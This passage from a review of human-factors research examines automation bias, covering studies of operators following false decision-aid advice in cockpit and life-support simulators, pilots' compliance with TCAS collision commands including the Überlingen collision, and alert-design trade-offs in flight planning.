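Only one student with the aid rejected all six false directions, and nearly a quarter followed every one. Yet students with the aid did better overall than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and, judging by the totals, about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people kept behaving this way with a less reliable aid, it would stop improving the overall score once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation counts every event equally, but in an aircraft, shutting down a healthy engine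 is far more serious than pressing a button late at a waypoint. An aid could therefore raise the average score and still make the flight more dangerous.

Workload does not explain the missed events, because unaided students caught 97% of the same events while doing the same joystick task. Students with the aid tracked the target no better and rated the work as equally difficult, so there is no sign that they used the attention they saved for anything else.

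The students underestimated how reliable the aid was. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated 81%, and they underestimated how often its directions were right by a similar margin. Students who thought it gave wrong directions more often tended to follow fewer of them. The strongest correlation, at 0.66, was between following false directions and agreeing afterwards that the aid had let the student offload responsibility. Offloading responsibility may have led students to follow false directions, or it may be how they explained their behaviour later.

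The undergraduates in Dixon and colleagues' study had a much less reliable aid and accepted its false alarms about half as often. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap fits the idea that people follow wrong advice more often when the aid is usually right.

### A second crew member, instructions and accountability

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 144 students work alone or in pairs to test whether a partner also helps catch an automated aid's mistakes. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the gauges and map, and solved multiplication problems that stood in for a copilot's other duties.

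Pairs made as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six false directions. If two people each accepted about half of the false directions independently, and either could stop the response, a pair would accept only about a quarter. The pairs accepted far more than that. Both members saw the same directive at the same time, and each may have assumed that the other was checking it. According to Skitka, professional pilots also made these errors in a parallel simulation at NASA, but everyone in that study flew in pairs, so only the student experiment shows whether adding a second person helps.

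The same experiment varied what the students learned beforehand. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directions, and they followed 3.84 of the six false ones on average. A second group was told that they must verify them and followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group also learned that people tend to trust such aids too much, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group but still 43% of the false directions.

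For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive, but it made no difference. Because the prompt accompanied both correct and false directives, the students couldn't use it to judge when a check was worthwhile, and they could learn to ignore it.

None of the training reduced omission errors, even though the most thorough version told students to watch the gauges when the aid was silent. A directive at least prompts the operator to check something, but when the aid misses an event, the operator has to remember to look without a prompt.

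In the cockpit study, Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots check more by holding them accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data. Careful pilots may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check, in which case an airline could not get pilots to check more by demanding accountability.

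### A simulator that records checking

The students' gauges stayed on the screen, so the researchers could not tell who had looked at them before pressing a button. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used AutoCAMS, a simulator of a space capsule's life-support system that hides the readings until the operator asks for them. Five subsystems regulate oxygen, nitrogen pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and nine kinds of fault can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor.

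When a fault occurs, a master alarm lights up, the aid displays a diagnosis, and the operator selects a repair. A correct repair takes a minute. After a wrong one, the alarm stays on and the operator has to control the affected system by hand. To check the diagnosis, the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph to see its values for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the operator records the carbon dioxide level every minute and responds to an icon that appears at random.

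This design let the researchers measure verification exactly. For each fault, they worked out which steps an operator needed to confirm or refute the diagnosis conclusively. The simplest faults required two readings, and moderately complex ones three or four. The most complex required two readings and two control actions, because the operator had to intervene and watch the effect before ruling out the alternative. The score was the share of these steps that the participant completed between the alarm and the first repair order.

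In the 2012 paper's first experiment, 56 engineering students took part in two sessions of four and a half hours each. They had all passed a test on diagnosing the faults, so they were much better prepared than Skitka's undergraduates, though none was a professional operator. A quarter worked without an aid, and the rest had one of three versions that left different amounts of the repair to the operator. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis.

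The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks, then gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. The share who did so ranged from 36% to 50% across the three versions of the aid, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of 14. Researchers disagree about whether more extensive automation makes such errors more likely. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult to diagnose from the readings.

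In Manzey's earlier experiments on the same simulator, with Elin Bahner and others, 21% of participants made commission errors in one case and 75% in another. These figures vary too widely for any of them to estimate how often operators in general follow wrong advice.

### Opening the right readings and still following the aid

Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. The students who caught the mistake did not open significantly more of the necessary readings than those who missed it.

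Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted it, but students who accepted it spent no longer per reading than they had on the earlier faults, when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who accepted it kept checking the readings but had stopped processing what they saw, and call this effect "looking-but-not-seeing".

The timings fit this account but do not prove it. Anyone who notices a contradiction will probably look longer, so noticing may have caused the extra time rather than resulted from it. Before the wrong diagnosis, the students who later caught it had spent no more time per reading than the others. A student who saw the contradiction and dismissed it at once would also have been quick.

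The researchers designed a second experiment to distinguish between these possibilities. In it, 88 engineering students used the version of the aid that carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had checked, and how the critical readings compared. This resembles the freeze-and-question technique for measuring situation awareness, except that the log also recorded what each participant had opened.

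*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported results from these 88 students and sorted their commission errors into three kinds. Some participants had not opened all the necessary readings. Others had opened them but could not report what they contained. The rest discounted the evidence, following the aid even though they could report the contradiction.

| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | First experiment | Second experiment |
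|---|---|---|
| All | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Had not opened every necessary reading | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened them all | 11 | 5 |
| Had opened them all and could report the contradiction | Not asked | 1 |

Four of the five students who had checked everything in the second experiment could not say correctly what they had seen. Three reported that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right, but the flow was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. Only 4 of the 77 students who caught the mistake had trouble recalling all the necessary readings they had checked.

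The three students who misreported the nitrogen flow made much the same error as the pilots who remembered signs of a fire. The students gave their reports directly after the decision, which left less time for memory to fill in missing details. Memory could still have played a part, because they had already committed to a diagnosis when they were questioned. A student who had briefly noticed the low flow might still have reported the value that matched his diagnosis. In Endsley's terms, these students appear to have failed at perception, even though the value was directly in front of them.

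Four people are weak evidence for a new kind of error, but something similar happens to trained operators. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which eye-tracking showed pilots looking at the indicator for the current mode of their flight management system, then making errors that implied they had not taken it in. If an airline or plant audited its operators by counting which instruments they looked at, it would have recorded all of these people as having verified the automation.

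### What an earlier failure changes

The second experiment also tested whether people check better after they have seen the aid fail. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. Then, in both halves, the aid was right either 5 or 20 times before the critical failure. The numbers who followed the wrong diagnosis were small:

| Had seen the aid fail before | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
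|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students with no experience of a failure made the error, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant, but it only just reaches the usual 5% level on an exact test, which is safer with so few errors. Bahner's earlier experiments support the result, since participants whose training included failures of the aid checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those whose training did not.

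Everyone in these experiments had been told that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it, but seeing it fail once made students check more thoroughly. Those who had seen a failure completed 97.4% of the necessary checks on later, correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. They did not take significantly longer to reach a decision.

The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly as it rose. An employer who surveyed operators' trust in an aid could therefore conclude that a lesson had worn off when it was still affecting what they did.

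This is encouraging for training, since an instructor can stage a failure in a simulator at little risk. How long the benefit lasts is much less certain. The longest sessions ran for about two hours, while a reactor operator may go for years without seeing a particular aid fail. The students who had seen a failure made two errors, both after 20 correct diagnoses rather than after 5. This would be expected if the effect fades, but two errors are too few to establish that it does.

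### Saved effort, justified trust or discounted evidence

Checking takes effort, and people with an aid can avoid some of it. The first life-support experiment partly supports this explanation. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. Those whose aid carried out the repair were the most likely to skip the control actions that complex checks required. Over time, students also stopped opening readings that were helpful but not essential, which was sensible because the essential readings were enough to expose a wrong diagnosis.

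Across the two experiments, the 13 students who followed the wrong diagnosis after an incomplete check may have done so to save effort. This explains less well why 16 others followed it after opening everything, because they had already done the work of finding the evidence. They may have been avoiding the mental effort of comparing each reading with the diagnosis, but that would be hard to distinguish from reduced attention.

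Another possibility is that following the aid was reasonable, since it had been right 18 times in a row before it failed. Students with the aid diagnosed nearly all of those 18 faults correctly, while students without it diagnosed about 91% correctly. Even counting the final fault, which 43% of the aided students got wrong, they averaged about 18.6 correct diagnoses out of 19, compared with about 17.3 for those without it.

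When time is short, a good record can justify leaving a reading unopened, but it is a much weaker reason for accepting a diagnosis that an open reading rules out. The readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis, according to Manzey and colleagues, and the students had the training to understand them. If justified trust were the main cause, we would also expect more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. The experiment found no significant difference, and students who had never seen a failure made more errors after 5. The pilots' behaviour is even harder to defend as reasonable trust, because they themselves said that a fire message without supporting signs was not a good enough reason to shut down an engine.

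The remaining explanation is that people see the contrary evidence but give it too little weight because the conflicting advice comes from a computer. Skitka tested this with written scenarios, so participants did not have to search for the evidence. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each with a different combination of stated reliabilities and distance from an airport.

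Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Individual scores clustered on both sides of zero, with some students leaning mildly towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

Two further scenarios, one about a car with low oil pressure and one about an overheating reactor, again produced averages close to zero. But in these, students tended to side with whichever source indicated a need for action over the one that implied nothing was wrong. In the reactor scenario, this tendency was strongest when failing to shut down could release radioactivity. The false fire message also indicated a need for action, while the other indicators gave no reason to act. Some of the pilots may therefore have shut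 down the engine because they preferred to act on a possible fire, and might have done the same if a gauge had indicated the fire and the computer had given no warning. A preference for action cannot explain the omission errors in the 1999 experiment, in which students with the aid failed to respond when the gauges showed that they should.

Discounting is an unlikely explanation for most commission errors, given the results of the scenarios and the questionnaire in the second life-support experiment, where only one of 11 students knowingly followed the aid against the evidence. Reduced attention fits better, both for people who never opened the readings and for those who opened them without noticing what they contained. However, the scenarios were less demanding than a simulator because the students had no other task and the text gave them the reliability of each source, which operators seldom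 know so precisely.

Each scenario stated that the computer and the gauges disagreed, so the scenario study comes closest to testing a display that flags the conflict. The cockpit and life-support simulators only made the contrary readings available, and operators had to discover the conflict themselves.

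## Collision alerts that contradict the traffic display or the controller

The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message made a commission error. With collision alerts, pilots often make the opposite mistake and reject a correct alert because the traffic display, the view outside or an air traffic controller contradicts it. They have only seconds to decide, and the result also depends on what the other aircraft's crew does.

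### Why TCAS needs both crews to obey

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The FAA, in guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, calls it a last-resort system for preventing mid-air collisions. TCAS uses signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft to estimate their distance and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left before a possible collision. Two aircraft 12,000 feet apart and closing at 400 feet a second, for example, have 30 seconds. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prepares the pilots and helps them find the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb" or "descend".

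When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other a command to descend. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) reports that the designers assumed each pilot would respond within five seconds, pull up or push over at a quarter of a g, and hold the commanded vertical speed for as long as the command lasted.

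A typical command calls for 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and have 20 seconds left once they are moving at that rate:

| What the crews do | Vertical gap after 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| One climbs and the other descends, as commanded | 1,000 feet |
| One follows its command and the other stays level | 500 feet |
| One descends as commanded and the other descends against its command | None |

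A crew that moves the wrong way does more harm than one that does nothing, because it cancels the other crew's correct response. In the cockpit and life-support experiments, by contrast, operators who rejected good advice harmed only their own performance.

### Airline pilots who flew something else

Pritchett and Hansman tested these assumptions with 18 airline pilots, who had an average of 15,200 flight hours. In a simulator, the pilots approached one of two parallel runways 4,300 feet apart while another aircraft approached the other. On every run, the other aircraft strayed towards them. They were flying in cloud, so they could see the other aircraft only on the traffic display. On two-thirds of the runs, a slightly modified TCAS issued commands.

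In about 40% of the runs with commands, the pilot's manoeuvre fell short of what the designers had assumed. The commands still had a large influence. Without them, the pilots' manoeuvres matched what TCAS would have commanded only about a quarter of the time.

Two-thirds of the pilots' responses began within the five seconds allowed, but 39% of those did not match the command, so slow reactions were not the main reason for noncompliance. Pilots who did not follow the vertical command turned significantly more often than those who did, perhaps because they thought turning away made a climb or descent unnecessary.

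Near misses, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, were less common when pilots saw the commands and when they followed them. But the difference was statistically significant only between pilots who saw a command and followed it and pilots who saw none and flew something else. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that rejecting a displayed command led to near misses. Pritchett and Hansman also contradict themselves on whether pilots followed commands more or less often in one of the hazardous scenarios, so differences between scenarios could explain part of the pattern. Commands significantly reduced encounters within 1,000 feet even when pilots did not follow them exactly, perhaps because the alert prompted them to act.

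The pilots used four combinations of traffic displays. The simplest was a moving map like the one TCAS already used, with a symbol for the other aircraft and its relative altitude. An enhanced map added a close-up view and showed the other aircraft's proper approach path as a fan. The other two combined one of these maps with a view of the traffic on the primary flight display, which shows speed and attitude.

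Pilots rated the richest combination 11 times better than the plain map when Pritchett and Hansman asked which display gave the clearest picture. Yet they followed the commands significantly less often with the enhanced map than with the plain one, and near misses were more common with the new displays. Seventeen of the 18 pilots liked seeing the other aircraft's approach path, and some said they no longer had to monitor how fast the aircraft was converging. TCAS bases its alerts on convergence, but showing the path may have encouraged pilots to judge instead by whether the other aircraft had left it.

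The enhanced map also had the benefit of reducing early evasive manoeuvres. In 17% of approaches, pilots took evasive action before any alert, while the other aircraft was still flying normally. They did this significantly less often with the enhanced map than with the plain one. The enhanced map seems to have reassured pilots during normal flight, but also to have made them less willing to follow the alert when the other aircraft strayed. Early manoeuvres may have been unusually common in the simulator, because the other aircraft strayed on every run and pilots could learn to expect it.

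The pilots rated the procedures with TCAS four times better than the one without it, and they ranked fully manual and fully automatic avoidance lowest. Pritchett and Hansman interpret this to mean that pilots judged the danger for themselves while TCAS was assessing it, and treated its command as one more piece of information.

### Two tests for the same intruder

Pritchett and Hansman ran a second experiment without alerts to find out what test people use on their own. Two of the 19 participants were airline pilots, and 11 were students who had never flown. The approach paths were now 2,000 feet apart. Participants pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft was blundering towards them, then chose one of six escape manoeuvres.

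On average, participants reacted when the other aircraft was 1,346 feet to the side, and this distance was similar for most slow and fast intruders. The timing of their reactions ranged from 34 seconds before the closest approach to 13 seconds after it. Arrows showing the intruder's heading or predicted path did not lead participants to judge by time instead of distance. In the fastest-developing scenario, 91% of reactions came too late for any of the six manoeuvres to work.

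A third experiment compared two criteria for sounding an alert. The first, like the one people seemed to use, was based on distance and triggered an alert when the intruder came within 1,350 feet to the side. Pritchett and Hansman call it the NTZ criterion, after the "non-transgression zone" that controllers monitor between parallel approaches. The second, developed at MIT, triggered an alert when the probability of a collision reached one in a thousand even if the pilot climbed and turned away at once. The boundary for this alert changed shape every second with the intruder's speed, heading and bank.

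Two intruders on a collision course show the difference. The slow one turns 15 degrees towards the pilot's path, and the fast one flies straight across its own approach path at 35 degrees:

| | Slow intruder | Fast intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways closing speed | About 60 feet a second | About 150 feet a second |
| Distance alert | At 1,350 feet, 22 seconds before collision | At 1,350 feet, 9 seconds before collision |
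| Probability alert | At 960 feet, 17 seconds before collision | At 1,780 feet, 12 seconds before collision |

The distance criterion gives the most warning for the slow intruder, when the pilot needs it least. But the probability criterion is harder to believe, because it sounds an alert when the fast intruder is only 220 feet off its own approach path, yet gives no alert for the slow one until five seconds after most people would have reacted. A pilot judging by distance could conclude that the system both gives false alarms and misses real threats.

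The probability criterion gives fewer false alarms than the distance criterion when the intruder will pass more than 1,000 feet away. In the scenario that tested this, the probability criterion gave a false alarm 46% of the time, and the distance criterion gave one every time. When the intruder would pass 500 to 600 feet away, just outside the definition of a near miss, both gave false alarms almost every time.

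### Making the display agree with the alert

Pritchett and Hansman had 12 people test the remedy of drawing the alert's criterion on the display. None of them were airline pilots. Three were flying instructors, six had some flying experience and three were students with no flying experience.

The participants used a plain map, a map with the distance boundary and a map with the probability boundary. Each map appeared without alerts, with distance alerts and with probability alerts, so the boundary matched the alert in some combinations and contradicted it in others. Each participant flew four scenarios with each of the nine combinations, or 36 runs in all. They were told to use their best judgement, so they were free to reject an alert.

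Without alerts, participants' reactions moved significantly closer to whichever boundary the display showed. With probability alerts, participants reacted closest to the alert when the display showed the matching boundary and furthest from it when the display showed the distance boundary, but reactions varied too much for these differences to be statistically significant. With distance alerts, reactions moved significantly closer to the alert when the display showed either boundary, including the one that contradicted the alert, so agreement between display and alert cannot explain both shifts.

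The results for late reactions also fit the theory poorly. Participants were less likely to react too late to the fast intruder when they saw the probability boundary, but the difference was significant only when the alerts followed the distance criterion. The experiment shows that drawing a boundary changes when people act, but it is much weaker evidence that a match between boundary and alert makes people follow the alert. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, a conference version, claims in its abstract that agreement significantly improved participants' acceptance of alerts, which goes further than the results.

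Pritchett then ran a larger study, in which 45 people each completed 45 runs, and published a summary under the same title, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*. This time the matching effect was significant for probability alerts. People reacted closest to the probability criterion when both the display and the alert used it, and furthest from it when the alert used it but the display showed the distance boundary. Pritchett concluded that displays should not show familiar information that can contradict a better but less intuitive alert.

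That is an argument for suppression, but it needs some caution. The summary gives no significance levels and does not identify the participants. Pritchett also acknowledges that the probability boundary may only have prompted people to react earlier, without bringing them closer to the criterion. People generally reacted after both criteria had triggered, so any earlier reaction would look like better agreement. The airline pilots took fewer needless evasive actions when they could see the other aircraft's approach path, so a designer who removed such a feature to protect the alert could lose that benefit.

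Agreement between the display and the alert was not enough to make people react quickly. Participants in the larger study reacted about five seconds after an alert on average. That delay would leave a pilot seven of the 12 seconds that the probability criterion provides for a fast intruder. People also continued to prefer the distance criterion. They reacted much closer in time to the alert when the display and alert both used distance than when both used probability.

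### A formal model of conflicting alerts

In these experiments, an alert conflicted with a person's own judgement. The same difference in logic can also make two automated systems conflict. Song and Kuchar call this "dissonance" and represent the situation as a space of possible states, such as every combination of distance and closing speed. Each alerting system divides this space into regions with different alert levels. Overlaying the two systems' regions shows which combinations of alerts an operator could receive.

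Song and Kuchar identify two main causes of disagreement between alerting systems. One is a difference in logic. For example, a system that alerts when an intruder is 1,350 feet away and another that alerts 15 seconds before a collision will sound together only if the intruder is closing at 90 feet a second. The time-based system sounds first if the intruder is faster and second if it is slower. The other cause is sensor error. Two identical systems can disagree if one sensor places the intruder 150 feet closer than the other does. At a closing speed of 150 feet a second, their alerts would be a second apart. They analyse logic differences mathematically, because a designer can calculate exactly where these will occur, and treat sensor errors as probabilities.

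Two systems' outputs can differ without conflicting. The enhanced terrain system, for example, is designed to sound first. Kuchar also describes designs in which one system only informs the pilot about the situation while the other issues commands, so the pilot never has to choose between two commands. Another design assigns each nearby aircraft to one system. A specialised alerting system would watch the aircraft on the parallel approach, and TCAS would watch all other traffic.

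Commands that sound compatible can also conflict. If a parallel-approach system assumes a climbing turn and TCAS commands a climb, a pilot might think that the turn satisfies both. But TCAS assumes a climb without a turn, and Kuchar points out that a climbing turn may therefore not guarantee enough vertical separation. This concern applies to the MIT criterion, which assumes that the pilot will climb and turn away.

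Designers mainly need to know which conflicts could end in an accident. Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. avoidance and mitigation*, work backwards from dangerous outcomes to find the states of disagreement that can lead to them. Suppose a pilot on the parallel approach needs 10 seconds to escape and waits until both alerts have sounded. The second alert leaves 17 seconds with the slow intruder, so the disagreement is harmless, but it leaves only nine with the fast one, which is not enough time to escape.

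Song and Kuchar propose changing the alert thresholds or the way the process is controlled. In the example, moving the distance threshold out to 1,500 feet would give the full 10 seconds to a pilot who waits, but would also produce more false alarms. Telling pilots to act on the first alert would give them 12 seconds without changing either system, but they would then respond to both systems' false alarms.

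Song's thesis on the same method, *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, applies it to TCAS and a proposed system called Airborne Conflict Management. Song derives conditions that the proposed system's manoeuvres must satisfy to avoid conflicting with TCAS as an encounter develops. Meeting these conditions removes the conflict before a pilot sees it, without withholding anything from the pilot. This works only if designers can change at least one of the systems, and they cannot do that when the second source is a controller.

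### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to Bloomberg's *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds*, TCAS ordered the Russian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they descended. The DHL crew also descended, following their own TCAS. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

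The TCAS commands would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The controller's instruction would also have separated them if the DHL jet had stayed level. Instead, the DHL crew followed TCAS and the other crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

Law (2002), who managed the collision-avoidance programme at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, described a similar conflict in a bulletin published in the month of the collision. An ATR 72 and a Boeing 737 were flying towards each other in cloud at 7,000 feet. The controller was busy with another conflict and told the 737 to descend when the aircraft were less than five nautical miles apart. A few seconds later, TCAS commanded the ATR to descend, and its pilot did so. Because TCAS coordinates its commands between aircraft, it would have commanded the 737 to climb, contradicting the controller's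 instruction.

TCAS and controllers are most likely to give opposing instructions when the crew has least time to resolve them, which partly explains the timing in Law's case. TCAS gives no alert if a controller separates the aircraft early enough, so a controller who notices a conflict late is likely to give an instruction at about the same moment as TCAS gives its commands. The controller may also not know what TCAS has commanded until a pilot reports it by radio, which uses up more of the time.

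A rule that crews always obey the controller would not have solved the problem in Law's case, because the controller instructed only one of the two aircraft and the other crew had only the TCAS command to follow. TCAS coordinates the commands it gives the two crews, provided both aircraft carry working equipment.

### The precedence rule in practice

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, gives TCAS priority. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft, according to a summary of the rule by OPSGROUP, an information network for flight crews and operators. United States guidance also lets pilots decline to follow an advisory if they have definitely identified the other aircraft by sight and can stay clear of it.

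With a precedence rule, pilots do not have to decide which source is correct, but they still have to use some judgement. A pilot who hears a stall warning during a TCAS climb has to decide whether the warning is real. A pilot who relies on the exception for traffic in sight has to be sure that the visible aircraft caused the alert.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL used radar data from the core area of Europe to compare pilots' responses with TCAS commands, and concluded that pilots often do not fly the commands correctly. They also found that each day some aircraft flew with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives only traffic advisories.

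Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that crews followed only 38% of the commands. In 58% of cases, crews did not follow the command or flew in the opposite direction. Opposite responses alone made up 34%, according to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA). Crews did markedly better 12 seconds after the command, which suggests that some had been slow to respond rather than refusing, but almost a third of responses were still incorrect.

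Compliance was worse for commands to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that it never exceeded 30%, however long the command lasted, and that about half of pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even with a generous margin. These pilots may have believed they were complying.

Surveys of pilots suggest much better compliance. In one by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, which covered 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, crews had not followed 15% of commands. An earlier simulator study showed that the result depends heavily on how compliance is measured. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of a command's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

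| Evidence | Share of commands not followed, or not followed fully |
|---|---|
| Pilot questionnaires from 1993, cited by Pritchett and Hansman | 24.7%, all intentional |
| Airline pilots on simulated parallel approaches, 1997 | About 40% |
| Pritchett and Fleming's simulator runs | 32% |
| Drozdowski and Michalski's radar data | Up to 62% |
| EUROCONTROL and IATA survey | 15% |

These figures do not establish a trend, because the questionnaires count only what pilots remember and are willing to report, while radar also captures responses that were too weak or too late. Radar cannot show why pilots responded as they did. A crew that flew the wrong way may have relied on what it saw, obeyed a controller or misunderstood the command. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL also acknowledges that its study is not well suited to showing directly whether the incorrect responses reduced safety.

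In the EUROCONTROL and IATA survey, pilots most often said they had not followed a command because they could see the other aircraft. This reason accounted for 45% of the commands not followed. After the radar results appeared, the pilots' and controllers' federations warned crews not to assume that an aircraft they can see is the one on the TCAS display. A pilot who sees the wrong aircraft could confidently reject a correct command without disregarding any evidence he knew about.

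### When seconds count

A rule is most justified when operators cannot check an alert both quickly and reliably. On the simulated parallel approaches, the participants' own test left them nine seconds to escape a fast intruder, compared with 12 for the probability alert. Most of the participants who used this test were not airline pilots, but the airline pilots on the earlier approaches also seemed to judge by how far the other aircraft had strayed.

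Comparing the possible harms also favours obeying a collision alert. If a needless climb does a thousandth of the harm of a collision, following the command is worthwhile even if only about one alert in a thousand is real. This overstates the case for obeying, because an avoidance manoeuvre can itself cause a collision between two aircraft that would have passed safely. Pritchett and Hansman list such induced collisions among the possible results of an alert. An engine-fire message is different, because a needless shutdown loses the aircraft an engine and the pilots have other indicators they can check. A general instruction to obey alerts would therefore help with collision alerts but do harm with engine-fire messages.

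Pilots still have reason to use their own judgement because they may have information that TCAS lacks, such as another crew's intentions heard over the radio. Pritchett and Hansman argue that pilots also check commands because they worry that the system will fail or because they trust their own decisions more. Pilots now receive commands too rarely to learn from experience whether to trust them. Bloomberg reports 1,184 commands in the radar study, and Drozdowski and Michalski report nine million flight hours, or about one command per 7,600 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine or ten years.

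Because TCAS commands are rare, pilots also find it hard to turn a written rule into a habit without practice. Pritchett and Fleming found that a training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator sessions with realistic scenarios that crews don't know in advance. Instructors therefore have to teach pilots to follow a TCAS command without checking it first, although the same pilots must learn to check an engine-fire message before acting on it.

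Automating the response is another way to enforce the rule. Airbus has a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow its commands. When Pritchett and Fleming tested automatic execution, full compliance rose overall, but the share of time in compliance fell greatly for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because such a climb seems to head towards the danger, although the results do not establish this. If so, automatic execution would not have ended the disagreement, because pilots could still take back control and reject the command after the aircraft had begun to follow it.

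## Advice given before the operator has judged, in flight planning and emergency medicine

A TCAS command leaves the pilot only seconds to act, so it hardly matters how many other manoeuvres he considers. Planning a route around a thunderstorm allows more time, and even a doctor treating an injured child may have a minute or two to decide whether the child needs blood. In both cases the operator can compare several options, so designers can choose whether the aid gives its advice before or after that comparison.

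Early advice can change which explanations an operator considers and how carefully he weighs them, as well as his final choice. Suppose the program at the tank reports an overflow before the operator has looked at anything. He may go straight to the sight glass to see whether the level is high, and never ask whether a flow meter has drifted. Or he may think of the faulty flow meter but dismiss it too easily because the program has already given him an answer. He needs help finding the alternative in the first case, and help comparing it with the program's answer in the second.

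### A route planner in three versions

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied both effects with 30 airline pilots, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots used a planning tool that displayed the current weather, a one-hour forecast, and the fuel and arrival time for each route. They planned four flights with storms ahead and said aloud what they were thinking. Ten pilots used each version of the tool:

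| Version | How the pilot got a new route |
|---|---|
| Sketching | The pilot drew it from one waypoint to the next, and the computer worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival time |
| On request | The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer found the shortest route within them |
| Automatic | The computer proposed a route with no forecast turbulence or rain as soon as it detected a problem, and the pilot could still use the other two tools |

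All three groups could open the same weather displays. The computer had one serious weakness, which was that it treated the forecast as certain.

The table below gives the number of pilots, out of ten in each group, who chose the computer's route or went the same way round the storm, and the number who worked out routes in more than one direction. Pilots with the sketching version never saw the computer's route, so those who chose it or went the same way did so on their own.

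| Flight | Went the computer's way: sketching / on request / automatic | Worked out more than one direction: sketching / on request / automatic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 9 / 9 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 6 / 9 / 10 | 8 / 5 / 4 |
| 3 (poor proposal) | 1 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 / 9 |
| 4 | 5 / 5 / 7 | 6 / 5 / 9 |

On the first flight, from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Six of the ten who sketched their own routes stayed further away from it than the computer's route did. The think-aloud records suggest this was because drawing a northern route required choosing the next leg at a particular waypoint, so these pilots zoomed in on that part of the map and saw that one of the legs passed close to the forecast storm. Some then began to ask what would happen if the storm moved further than expected.

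Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other versions viewed the computer's route on a map of the whole country and concluded that it looked fine. They could have zoomed in too, but nothing in their task led them to. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because it does not identify the step where the pilots' reasoning diverged. They had not predicted this result, and admit that they overlooked the uncertainty of the weather on this flight much as the pilots with the automatic version did. The computer's route was reasonable, so its influence did no harm in this case.

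Working without advice had a drawback on the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet. Four of the pilots who sketched went south of the storm and met headwinds. Their route used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three of the pilots in this group had never opened the wind display.

### When the proposed route was poor

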